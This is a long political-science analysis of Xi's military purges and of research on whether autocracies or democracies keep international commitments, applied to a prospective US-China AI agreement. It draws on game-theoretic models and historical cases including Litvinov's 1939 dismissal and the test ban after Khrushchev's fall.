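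The officials who deal with Washington on AI have mostly survived the purges. The list does not include Wang Yi, He Lifeng or any head of the science ministry or the internet regulator. The Politburo offers a rough comparison between soldiers and civilians. Two of its 24 members in 2022 were generals, and both are gone, while the Party has expelled only one of the 22 civilians, Ma Xingrui. He was the third sitting member to fall since 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026). All seven members of the Standing Committee sat on the platform in October. China's promises on testing models and reporting accidents therefore depend on a more stable group of officials than its promises about military AI do.

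### What the empty posts have changed

Lin and colleagues also looked at 52 key military posts in February 2026. Confirmed office-holders filled only 11 of them. Acting commanders or commissars filled 23, about 12 seemed to be empty, and the researchers had no information on the other six. Xi named two new generals in early July, which ABC News' *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) described as a possible sign of reorganisation at the top. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that many senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders a month later.

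According to Fravel, the gap will take years to close because an officer normally serves three to five years in one grade before moving to the next. The purges have removed or sidelined 38 officers at the level of regional commander or service chief, and 56 at the grade below, which supplies their replacements. Xi can shorten the waiting time, but the officers he promotes will then have less experience.

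Routine military activity has continued, with Chinese aircraft and ships more active around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan in 2025 than in 2024, but larger operations seem to have suffered. In 2024 the army launched big exercises around Taiwan within four days of the events that provoked them. In April 2025, weeks after the Eastern commander and He Weidong disappeared, it took 19 days to respond, and the exercise was less complex. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Beijing may have had political reasons for waiting, and exercise counts vary from year to year, so the purges are a likely but unproven cause. Within a week of getting a new leader in December 2025, the Eastern command ran a large, well-planned exercise.

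Lin and colleagues question whether acting commanders have the authority or experience to make larger changes or handle an unexpected accident. Of the doubts they raise, this is the most relevant to AI promises. New rules on AI in military operations would be one such change, and an AI system firing on the wrong target would be the kind of accident that the planned crisis line is meant to contain.

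### Did Zhang Youxia leak nuclear secrets?

The gravest accusation against Zhang Youxia is that he passed information about China's nuclear weapons to the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported the accusation in January 2026, citing people familiar with an internal briefing. If it were true, the purge would look less like domestic politics and more like a response to a serious security breach.

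No public evidence supports the espionage charge, and the charges reported in September did not include spying. Thomas Christensen, who had earlier called the corruption charge "a red herring", thinks the espionage charge is "likely specious". He points out that accusing a respected commander of treason is useful because it explains to other officers why he had to be removed and makes it dangerous to defend him.

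The claim about nuclear secrets remains unproven. It came from a briefing held to justify Zhang's removal, and the people who gave the briefing had strong reason to make him look guilty. The Party's silence does not disprove the claim, since a government that had lost nuclear secrets would want to hide the loss, but an account of the purges that depends on it would be weak.

### Why Xi keeps purging

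Wuthnow (2026) makes the fullest attempt to test the explanations in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*. He studied the careers of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list to see which of four explanations fitted them best.

| Explanation | Who should fall if it is right | What the careers show |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up one corrupt sector | People who worked in that sector | Until June 2024, 13 of 15 had links to the Rocket Force or weapons buying. Afterwards, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere |
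| Factional struggle | Clients of one patron | 18 had served alongside or near He Weidong and 10 had a similar link to Miao Hua, but most had no link to either |
| Xi securing his power | Possible rivals and their followers | Xi had appointed the targets himself, and few had long ties to Zhang Youxia |
| Making the army ready for war | Commanders responsible for combat | 16 of the 25 who fell after June 2024 were operational commanders |

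Wuthnow concludes that concern about combat readiness explains more of the purges than any other motive. Xi wants the military to reach a set of goals by 2027, its centenary. In Wuthnow's account, faulty missiles and corrupt contracts in the Rocket Force alarmed Xi, and investigators then moved on to other parts of the military and to more senior officers. The military's discipline inspectors also had orders to look in 2025 for training unrelated to real combat. An official list from March 2015, during Xi's first wave of purges, named 31 generals, mostly lower-ranking army officers in regional posts with little responsibility for fighting. The current wave, by contrast, has removed fleet, missile and regional commanders.

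Christensen objects that corruption was so common that nobody near the top could have avoided it. If every general has taken or tolerated bribes, bribery cannot explain why some are purged and others stay. Wuthnow partly answers this by arguing that Xi removes the worst performers and keeps capable generals even if they benefited from the corruption. But outsiders cannot see how well a Chinese general trains his troops, so this explanation is hard to disprove.

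The same facts can also fit two explanations. Several of the purged officers served under He Weidong when he ran the Eastern Theater Command from 2019 to 2022. They may have formed a clique that Xi wanted to break up, or they may equally have faked exercise results together, which would be a failure of readiness. Wuthnow thinks a clique unlikely, partly because the political commissar who worked beside He in those years kept his post. Career records show who worked together, which is not enough to establish who was loyal to whom.

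Wuthnow's sample also ends in December 2025, and politics has become more prominent since. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the September charges of forming cliques and factions "unprecedented". The Asia Society's analysts think the summer removals targeted what remained of Zhang Youxia's network. Wuthnow accepts that the desire to protect Xi's power fits Zhang's case best, since He Weidong's fall had left Zhang and Liu as the only CMC members with operational experience. The most plausible account is therefore that the campaign began as an effort to repair the missile force, spread as investigators found similar problems elsewhere, and by 2026 had also become a way to remove anyone with a following of his own.

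The other common explanation is the party congress due in the second half of 2027, which explains the purge's pace in 2026 better than its start. Most observers expect Xi to seek a fourth term at the congress, and Chen Gang told Loo that the October vote helps to lay the groundwork. The Party was also preparing in 2026 to choose a new Central Committee. But the purge started nine months after the last congress, when Xi had just won a third term and faced no visible rival, so preparing for the 2027 congress cannot have been its original purpose.

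Neil Thomas of the Asia Society doubts that the turmoil makes Xi more likely to take risks abroad. He told NPR that the October meeting shows how much work Xi thinks the Party still needs to become effective and loyal, and that Xi is unlikely to risk using force until he is more comfortable with the Party. If Thomas is right, Xi may also want calm relations with Washington for the next year or so. That would give him a reason to keep the AI talks going, but the reason could disappear once he has dealt with his troubles at home.

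### Will it stop?

After the army's crackdown in Beijing in June 1989, rival camps fought for control of the military, and by mid-1992 six of the seven regional commanders had changed and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. John Culver notes in a CSIS essay that the turnover ended on the eve of that year's party congress. The officers who won then led the army's modernisation. If the current purges ended the same way in 2027, foreign governments would have a stable set of Chinese commanders to deal with.

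Other signs suggest a longer campaign. In the October communiqué, the Party declared that it had removed the serious dangers hidden in its own ranks and in the military, but a senior discipline official told reporters the next day that eradicating the breeding ground for corruption "remains a formidable task". Investigators also opened cases that month against a former mayor of Chongqing and a vice-mayor of Beijing. Wuthnow adds a structural reason to expect the campaign to continue. The army investigates itself, and the purges have weakened every internal watchdog except the discipline inspectors, who now have few rivals to check them.

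Xi has also purged officers he promoted himself. Lin and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 officers he had promoted to the top rank from 2020 onwards had been purged or possibly purged by February 2026. In July 2023, after the Rocket Force's leaders were removed, he appointed Wang Houbin, an admiral from outside the service, to lead it. By October 2025 the Party had expelled Wang too.

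## Do autocracies keep agreements less often than democracies?

Autocracies have broken military alliances more often than democracies have, especially after power passed to a leader with different backers. In several studies, autocracies run by a party look closer to democracies than to one-man regimes, although critics dispute some of that evidence. The main studies track changes of leader, so they do not measure what happens to an agreement when the ruler stays and his subordinates are purged. That is the situation in China, where Xi has purged officers he chose himself. The historical record does not show that he would discard a promise to a foreign government as easily.

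### Who can punish a leader?

Most of this research starts from a theory about threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who expect to give way therefore have a reason to do so early, and an opponent can infer that a leader who carries on is probably serious. Many scholars concluded that democracies had an advantage in making credible threats, since voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them. The same reasoning extends to promises, because a leader who would lose office for breaking an agreement is easier to trust.

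In 2008, the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged the idea of a democratic advantage. She argued that dictators also depend on supporters, and that the officials around a dictator can sometimes remove him. To do so, each official must be confident that the others will join. Weeks compared this to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, but a hunter who doubts the others does better catching rabbits alone. An official who moves against the ruler without support may lose his life. A ruler who controls the secret police can keep officials from becoming confident in one another, and he can fill senior posts with people who would lose power if he did.

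Soviet history has examples of both situations. The men who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the secret police (the KGB) and of majorities in the Party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him, and nearly all senior officials kept their jobs after he fell. Stalin, by contrast, controlled the police himself and could arrest or kill anyone he suspected.

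The threat of punishment makes a leader's promises more credible only if foreigners can also see that he could be punished. Weeks pointed to North Korea, where Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave outsiders no reason to think that his colleagues could restrain him. A purge can therefore make a ruler's promises less credible both by weakening the people who might hold him to them and by showing foreigners how weak those people are.

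Weeks tested the argument on more than 1,500 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often states that faced a threat or an attack responded with military action, reasoning that a government is less likely to resist a threat it believes. She controlled for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake. Targets resisted an estimated 27 per cent of the time when the challenger was an established democracy or a party regime, compared with about 37 per cent for military regimes, 44 per cent for new democracies and 48 per cent for personalist regimes.

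### Doubts about audience costs

In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who had been punished at home for backing down from a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats they could not back out of, and their publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not reason about these audience costs the way the theory supposes.

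In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the collections of disputes scholars had used contained few real threats, and that a state that does not respond militarily has not necessarily given in. In those collections, a patrol boat seizing a foreign trawler can count as starting a dispute, and a government that merely protests can count as not resisting. Downes and Sechser instead examined cases in which one state had made an explicit demand backed by force, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states'. Their criticism applies equally to Weeks's comparison of party and personalist regimes, which used the same kind of data.

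Gibler and Hutchison (2011) found another source of bias. Democracies rarely quarrel over territory, the issue most likely to lead to war, so their leaders can choose the crises in which they take a public stand. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, scholars had also used regime type as a stand-in for audience costs, so they could not test whether the two go together.

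The theory may fit promises about AI less well than it fits threats. An audience can hold a leader to a promise only if it learns of a breach and objects to it. If a Chinese unit let its drones choose targets despite the Shenzhen understanding, senior officers might well know, but they would have little reason to punish Xi for gaining an advantage over the United States. American voters might be just as forgiving of their own president. An audience that dislikes concessions to a rival may even reward a leader for breaking an agreement.

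### What broke 304 alliances

Alliances are a more direct test, because they are written promises and their endings leave a record. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. They separated alliances that governments broke from those that ran their course, ended when a member was conquered, or gave way to a new agreement. Governments broke 105, about a third, and renegotiated another 75.

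The risk that an alliance would end in violation was 55 per cent lower when its members were democracies. If a hypothetical alliance of autocracies has a 6 per cent chance of violation each year, its chance of surviving ten years unbroken is about 54 per cent. If the yearly risk is 55 per cent lower, at 2.7 per cent, that chance rises to about 76 per cent. This is a large effect, but several other features of an alliance mattered as much as democracy did. In the table below, an early end means either violation or renegotiation.

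| Feature of the alliance | Risk compared with other alliances |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has shifted by more than 10 per cent | Early end: 88 per cent higher |
| A member's political institutions have changed markedly | Early end: 53 per cent higher |
| The members are democracies | Violation: 55 per cent lower |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | Violation: 59 per cent lower |
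| The agreement also covers non-military matters | Violation: 62 per cent lower |
| The agreement is a formally ratified treaty | Violation: no clear difference |

The result for treaties surprised Leeds and Savun, who had expected ratification to make a promise harder to break. They also found that alliances with a lot of joint military planning in peacetime were more likely to end in violation, but could not clearly explain why. Both findings are reasons not to assume that a more formal or elaborate AI agreement would be safer.

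Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001 fared when a new leader came to power with the support of different social groups from the previous leader's. These changes made autocracies more likely to abandon an alliance before its agreed end, but made no difference in democracies. A new democratic leader inherits courts, a legislature and officials with stakes in existing policy, whereas an autocrat who has just displaced a rival group may face few people able to object.

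Leeds and Mattes (2022) found the same pattern in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. After a change of coalition, democracies kept to their previous course more consistently than autocracies in alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly and economic sanctions. In trade, both tended to change. Leeds said in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and some of Trump's first-term decisions might be exceptions to a hundred-year pattern, and that political polarisation could alter it.

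Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that, among autocracies, party regimes should cooperate more with other states than personalist or military regimes do, because their leaders answer to colleagues, cannot change policy as freely and are easier for outsiders to understand. Using records of friendly and hostile acts between states, drawn from news reports from 1990 to 2004, they found that party regimes were more cooperative. *Credible Autocracies*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that two party regimes come into conflict about as often as two democracies do. Neither result shows that party regimes keep their written promises, since a government can be friendly in public while breaking an agreement in secret.

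Other evidence is less favorable to democracies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that shifting majorities make democracies less reliable when an ally goes to war, and found that they intervened for their allies less often than other states did. Foreign investors had taken Mexico to arbitration 19 times by the early 2010s, Canada 15 times and India nine, but had never taken Qatar, Belarus or Swaziland. These counts do not prove that the autocracies behaved better, because Mexico and Canada attract far more investment, and a company that still has a factory in Belarus may hesitate to sue its government.

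### States choose which promises to make

All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias because governments choose which agreements to join. Suppose 100 governments consider a ban on a new weapon. Eighty never wanted the weapon and sign. Five others sign and secretly build it. Compliance is 94 per cent, even though the treaty has not changed what any government does.

Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires governments that accept it not to restrict payments for imports and other routine transactions. Simmons (2000) found in *International Law and State Behavior* that governments that accepted the rule generally kept it. Democracies kept it somewhat less well than other states, though governments with a strong rule of law kept it better. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the IMF had encouraged governments to wait to accept until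 they were ready, so acceptance mostly identified states that had already changed their policy. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing governments that had been similar before one of them accepted, and still found that acceptance made a difference.

Governments choose which promises to make, and this could distort a comparison of regimes in either direction. Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2015 that democracies tend to write more limited alliance promises, for example to consult an ally in a crisis instead of fighting for it. Limited promises are easier to keep, so part of the democracies' good record may reflect caution when they signed. Autocrats can also be cautious. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons committed Xi to nothing he did not already want, so his keeping it would be weak evidence of how he would treat a limit that went against his interests.

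Secrecy probably makes autocracies look more reliable than they are. Leeds and Savun relied first on what governments said about their own alliances, and counted a pact as in force if its members confirmed it. Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977 and 1978, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken. This rule is reasonable for alliances because the injured partner usually notices a breach and can complain. It would miss a state that claimed to keep an AI agreement but broke it inside a laboratory, and a state without a free press or an independent legislature can hide such a breach for longer.

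Allies also want each other to be strong, whereas the United States and China want to limit each other, so each has more to gain from cheating than an ally would. Arms control between rivals would be a closer comparison, but there are too few such agreements for statistics of this kind. The alliance figures are therefore better evidence about how governments react to political change at home than about how likely a government is to keep any particular AI promise.

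### The American record

The United States has an unusually visible record of abandoning its own commitments. Four cases since 2000 are the most relevant to AI.

| Commitment | Form | How it ended | Conduct of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Treaty; the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 | George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | Russia wanted to keep it |
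| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political agreement without Senate approval | Trump left in May 2018 | Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Treaty; the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 | Trump gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | Washington had accused Russia of a breach since 2014 |
| Executive order on AI, 2023 | Presidential order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | None, as it was a domestic measure |

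The Iran case does the most damage to American credibility. The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Trump restored the sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. Iran was therefore worse off than it had expected to be when it agreed to the deal, and any state considering an AI agreement with the United States can conclude that Washington might abandon it even if the other side complies.

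The ABM and INF treaties both allowed a member to leave after six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, so the United States used a right that the other side had granted. Bush left the ABM Treaty because it forbade the defences he wanted to build against missiles from smaller states, and the Soviet Union, the original partner, no longer existed. This fits Leeds and Savun's finding that alliances tend to end early when the balance of power has shifted. The United States said it was leaving the INF Treaty because Russia had already broken it by deploying a banned missile. Russia denied this, but the NATO allies accepted the charge. If they were right, the United States withdrew openly after an increasingly personalist state had cheated in secret for years.

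The AI order was the legal basis for much of what the United States could have promised another country, though it was not itself such a promise. It required the developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Joe Biden signed it two days before the Bletchley summit, and it lasted less than 15 months. The Bletchley Declaration stayed in place, but the American rules that might have given it some substance were gone.

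The two treaties lasted 30 years or more, and the Iran deal lasted less than three. Four cases cannot establish a rule, particularly when they were chosen because they ended. Unlike the alliance statistics, though, they do suggest that agreements resting on a president's signature alone are fragile in a polarised country. A change of party explains the other two exits much better than it explains the exits from the treaties, which Republican presidents both signed and left.

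### Elections and purges as warnings

Foreign governments could see most of these reversals coming. Bush said in his first presidential campaign that he would leave the ABM Treaty if Russia refused to change it. During the Iran talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could easily cancel the deal. Trump then campaigned against the deal. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the AI order. Trump's announcement at a rally in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty was more sudden, though the dispute behind it had been public for four years.

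These warnings worked because audience costs apply to a leader's own promises. Trump had made no promises to Iran and had told his voters he would undo the agreement, so keeping it would have hurt him politically at home. The same elections that discourage leaders from breaking their promises can also bring in successors who campaigned on undoing their agreements.

Purges have given much less notice than elections. Beijing, for example, was silent about He Weidong for seven months. The charges against a purged official also seldom mention the policies the official managed. Foreign diplomats usually learn what the new policy is after an American election, but when a Chinese official disappears, Beijing rarely announces any policy change, so they have to guess whether the old policy still applies.

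Predictability is a mixed advantage, though, because a known date of danger makes a promise stronger for a while and then weaker. In the invented payoffs used earlier, each year of an agreement is worth one unit and cheating brings five at once. Suppose that an agreement with a democracy is safe between elections but has only an even chance of surviving each one, every four years. Just after an election, the future of the agreement is worth seven units, so both sides do better to keep it. In the last year before the next election it is worth only four, so cheating is the better choice. Suppose instead that an agreement with an autocracy has a 16 per cent chance of collapse every year, which gives it almost the same chance of lasting four years. Its future is always worth 5.25 units, just enough for both sides to keep it. This purge model gives both sides a steadier incentive, but it assumes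 that outsiders know the yearly risk, and in China they do not.

The United States also removes senior officials without much explanation. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term, and gave no detailed reason. But Brown did not disappear, and Trump named a successor in the announcement, so foreign officers knew who would replace him. The Senate confirmed the successor within two months. Xi, by contrast, has named no generals to the empty seats on the CMC.

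### Where China falls

The prediction for China depends heavily on which regime type a scholar assigns to it. Barbara Geddes, the political scientist whose categories Weeks used, identified party regimes by asking whether the party influenced policy, controlled most government jobs and had working local branches. China meets all three conditions. Her questions about personalist regimes included whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. Xi's command of the army and his removal of generals he had promoted himself strongly suggest that China meets these conditions too, which would make it a hybrid of the two types.

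Weeks grouped such hybrids with personalist regimes, and reported that treating them separately did not change her results. On that reading, China has moved from the group whose threats met resistance 27 per cent of the time towards the group whose threats met it 48 per cent of the time. But the comparison can easily exaggerate how personalist China has become. Three of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022 have fallen, against 17 of 26 in Kim Il Sung's purge, and the Central Committee still meets to confirm the penalties. Xi also has to govern through a party organisation that reaches every town.

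Some common measures would miss the shift. Leeds and Savun counted a change in political institutions when a country moved by at least two points on the scales of Polity, a database that rates how democratic or autocratic each state is. China's overall Polity score was the same in 2018, when Xi abolished the presidential term limit, as it was before he took power. In 2020, Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders offered a more useful way to think about such cases. They argued that institutions set a normal level of constraint on a leader, usually higher in democracies, but that leaders can tighten or loosen it by their own choices. Xi has loosened his constraints by removing colleagues who had followings of their own, and an American president does so by making an agreement without sending it to the Senate.

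Regime type therefore helps predict how a state will treat its commitments after power changes hands, but it is a poor guide to whether Xi will keep a given promise next year. That depends more on the terms of the promise and what he would lose by breaking it. The strongest finding about autocracies is that they abandon agreements after a change of coalition. This has not applied to China since Xi took over in 2012, because he has stayed in power. Even that handover did not bring in a new coalition in the usual sense, since both leaders came from the same party. The next handover may be less orderly. Xi is 73 and has no visible successor, and whoever follows him will inherit an elite that owes its posts to Xi personally. A successor who wanted to be safe might have to replace much of that elite, and an AI agreement made in Xi's name would then face the kind of transition that has broken alliances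 in other autocracies.

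## What happens to an agreement when its negotiators are removed?

Xi may rule for years before a successor has to decide what to do with his promises, but the officials and officers around him are already changing. A foreign government's more immediate worry is therefore that the people who negotiated an agreement for him, or who were supposed to carry it out, will disappear while he is still in power.

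Removing an agreement's negotiators can damage it in four ways. The most obvious is the loss of their knowledge and the trust they had built. A text records what two governments agreed, but seldom why a clause is vague or which reading each side accepted in private. For example, the September 2026 texts on the US-China AI channel do not define an incident, so the negotiators are the best guide to what the word covers. An American who has dealt with the same Chinese official for three years can also judge whether "a technical problem" really is one better than someone dealing with a stranger.

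A successor may have no stake in the deal because he earned no credit for it, and he may be afraid to defend a disgraced predecessor's work. Officials who keep their posts may come to fear foreign contact, especially when the charges against a colleague mention it, and start referring even small questions to their superiors. Removals also delay decisions, because posts stay empty or go to acting officials who avoid making them. A tariff schedule can usually wait six months, but a rule on testing AI models may be out of date by then.

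### How much turmoil can a deal withstand?

A repeated game helps to compare these kinds of damage. It extends the earlier example, and its payoffs are again invented. Two governments each gain 3 in a year when both honour an agreement and 1 in a year when neither does. A government that cheats while the other complies gains a larger amount, T, that year, but the other then stops complying and both gain 1 a year from then on.

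The weight on next year, d, is how much a government values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The continuation chance, c, is the chance that the agreement continues. If it lapses, both sides again get 1 a year.

Compared with having no agreement, honouring it brings each side an extra 2 this year, an expected 2 × d × c next year, 2 × (d × c)² the year after, and so on. The total is 2 ÷ (1 − d × c). Cheating brings an extra T − 1, once. Cooperation therefore holds if 2 ÷ (1 − d × c) is at least as large as T − 1, which rearranges to:

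d × c ≥ (T − 3) ÷ (T − 1)

If T is 9, the right side is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Suppose d is 0.9 and elite turmoil leaves the agreement unaffected in 70 per cent of years. In the other 30 per cent, the officials responsible for it lose their posts, and its future depends on their successors.

| What happens | Left side of the rule | Largest T at which the deal still holds |
|---|---|---|
| No turmoil at all | 0.90 | 21 |
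| Turmoil; successors always renew, but a year late | 0.87 | 16.7 |
| Turmoil; successors renew half the time | 0.765 | 9.5 |
| Turmoil; successors never renew | 0.63 | 6.4 |

If successors never renew the agreement, c is 0.7 and the left side is 0.63, so both governments do better by cheating immediately, even before any purge, and the deal fails. If successors renew it half the time, c rises to 0.85 and the left side to 0.765, which is just enough to sustain the deal. The deal holds only if successors renew it at least about 44 per cent of the time.

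In this model, a delay in renewing the deal does much less harm than a failure to renew it. If successors always renew but take a year to do so, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.87.

AI could make T unusually large. In most arms agreements, a government that cheats gains an advantage the other side can later match. But a government that secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, and used it to speed up its own AI research, might get so far ahead that its rival's refusal to cooperate no longer hurt it. If T is 12, the left side must reach 0.82 for the deal to hold, and it falls short if successors renew only half the time. If T is above 21, even two governments with no turmoil would cheat. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI could be that decisive, and a lead that a rival could close within months would raise T only a little. For the Lima statement on nuclear weapons,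 T is barely above 3, so the threshold is close to zero and the promise could survive almost any purge.

### Why secure rulers purge more

The game treats turmoil as equally likely every year, but rulers choose when to purge. Sudduth (2016) pointed out in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers would be reckless to purge when they fear a coup, as they are usually assumed to do, because officers who still have the strength to resist may strike first. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, the army took over the key state buildings within 17 hours.

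In Sudduth's explanation, officers compare their chance of a successful coup today with their chance after the purge. Suppose a coup would succeed 20 per cent of the time now and, without a purge, 30 per cent of the time next year. The ruler can then weaken the officers until next year's chance is also 20 per cent, and they will still prefer to wait. If their chance would fall even without a purge, a small one could provoke a coup. A ruler should therefore purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low.

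Sudduth tested this on a record of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were most likely to purge in their first few years. They faced little risk of another coup then, apparently because the first had just shown how many officers supported them. More generally, purges were more likely in years when a country's estimated coup risk was below its usual level, and lower risk went with more senior targets. Leaders who had purged often were also more likely to purge again.

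These findings suggest that the fall of a top general rarely means the ruler is about to fall too. A promise that rests on Xi's own wishes may be safer than the headlines imply, but one that depends on a particular officer is not safe even in a calm year. Sudduth counted a purge in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, or one in ten. If turmoil affected the hypothetical agreement that often, the left side would be 0.81 and the deal would hold, even if successors never renewed it. China has purged senior officers every year since 2023, so the example's 30 per cent is not unreasonably high, although many purges would not affect the officials who handle a given agreement. The data end nine years before Xi took power and cover soldiers and security ministers but not diplomats.

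### Litvinov's dismissal, 1939

Joseph Stalin's purge of the Soviet foreign ministry reached its diplomats. Maxim Litvinov, the foreign commissar, had spent years arguing for an alliance with Britain and France against Nazi Germany, and in the spring of 1939 he was negotiating one. On 2 May he received the British ambassador. The next day Stalin replaced him with Vyacheslav Molotov, who was already head of the government. The Soviet press announced the appointment with fanfare and put the dismissal in a small notice on the last page, according to a German telegram in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a collection of captured diplomatic papers. In Kirk (1939), *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, the American embassy passed on the official explanation that Litvinov had asked to go.

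By then, Litvinov's ministry was barely working. *The Soviet Diplomatic Corps and Stalin's Purges* (Kocho-Williams, 2008) reports that 62 per cent of the roughly 100 people in responsible posts were purged, and only 16 per cent are known to have kept their posts. In January 1939 Litvinov wrote to Stalin that he had no ambassador in nine capitals, including Washington, Tokyo and Warsaw. He also lacked nine counsellors, 22 secretaries, 30 consuls and vice-consuls, and 46 other political staff. Some embassies had been without an ambassador for more than a year. The secret police had to clear anyone serving abroad, and they were refusing many of the candidates Litvinov needed.

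Fear did as much damage as the vacancies. Diplomats came under suspicion because their work required them to know foreigners. American diplomats complained in 1937 that their Soviet counterparts had become impossible to talk to and could not be trusted to report accurately to Moscow. One Soviet envoy in Athens had received no instructions for several months. Alexandra Kollontai, another senior diplomat, cut back her meetings so much that her appointment book for 1938 was half its usual size. Litvinov tried to protect the experts he had left. When the Party wanted to recall his ambassador in Rome, Litvinov forbade him to come home. Litvinov's deputy warned that losing Fedor Veinberg, an official who dealt with western Europe, would be catastrophic because of his ability and his standing abroad. The police arrested Veinberg and five other senior officials in May 1939, the month Litvinov was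 dismissed.

In Britain, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) warned on 5 May that replacing a chief negotiator during delicate talks gave grounds for fearing a change of policy. Less than four months later, on 23 August, Molotov signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. The sequence of events makes it doubtful, however, that the dismissal prevented the alliance.

On 17 April, while Litvinov was still in office, the Soviet ambassador in Berlin told a German official that relations between the two countries could become "better and better". In March, Stalin had publicly warned Britain and France not to expect the Soviet Union to fight for them. Carley (2020) used Soviet, British and French archives in *Fiasco* and found deep mistrust on both sides well before May. Soviet officials had largely written off the two western powers after they agreed to the break-up of Czechoslovakia in 1938.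 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, disliked the idea of a Soviet alliance and gave way only slowly to his cabinet, even though an April poll found 87 per cent of the public in favour. The Soviet side made specific proposals that Britain was reluctant to accept.

Talks with Britain and France also continued under Molotov until August. Litvinov may not have been able to save them even if he had stayed. Time's *Maxim's Exit* described him at the time as a brilliant technician with little power, who did not even sit on the Politburo. His dismissal probably mattered more as a signal, including to Berlin, where a Soviet diplomat tried on 5 May to find out whether it would change Germany's attitude.

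Even after the purge had removed much of his ministry's staff, Molotov concluded a major pact with Germany in 1939, because Stalin wanted it and the terms suited both dictators. Germany, not the Soviet Union, broke the pact, by invading in June 1941. Losing diplomats seems to have hurt the slow, technical work of building trust with several suspicious partners much more than it hurt a quick bargain between two rulers. Negotiating an agreement on testing AI models or reporting accidents would be closer to that slow, technical work.

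### The test ban after Khrushchev, 1964

The Soviet Union's next big upheaval removed the ruler but left the negotiators in place. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. Nikita Khrushchev had made the treaty central to his policy towards the West. His colleagues removed him in October 1964.

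On the morning of 16 October 1964, CIA director John McCone told President Lyndon Johnson that the suddenness of Khrushchev's removal pointed to a serious dispute and so to some change of policy, perhaps an attempt to repair relations with China. He added that this was conjecture, according to his note in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). China exploded its first nuclear bomb the same day.

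The new leaders moved quickly to settle the question. That morning the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, spent 45 minutes with Johnson and delivered a message promising to keep working for peace (Johnson, *Statement by the President Following a Meeting With the Russian Ambassador*, 1964). Moscow also publicly appealed for friendship with the West, as The Press reported on 19 October (*Russian Call To End Nuclear Tests*, 1964). The next day Dobrynin proposed to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the two countries extend the treaty to all environments, which would have banned underground tests too. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964) records that Rusk asked for effective verification and Dobrynin repeated the standard Soviet position, so the idea went no further. A week after the coup, the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Review* (1964) noted how hard the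 new leaders were working to reassure the world but advised that "all bets should still be hedged".

The treaty is still in force. One reason it survived the upheaval is that the people who knew it best kept their posts. Andrei Gromyko, who had signed it for Moscow, remained foreign minister for another two decades, and Dobrynin stayed in Washington even longer. The new leaders had also sat in the ruling bodies with Khrushchev when he agreed to the ban, so it was partly their own policy.

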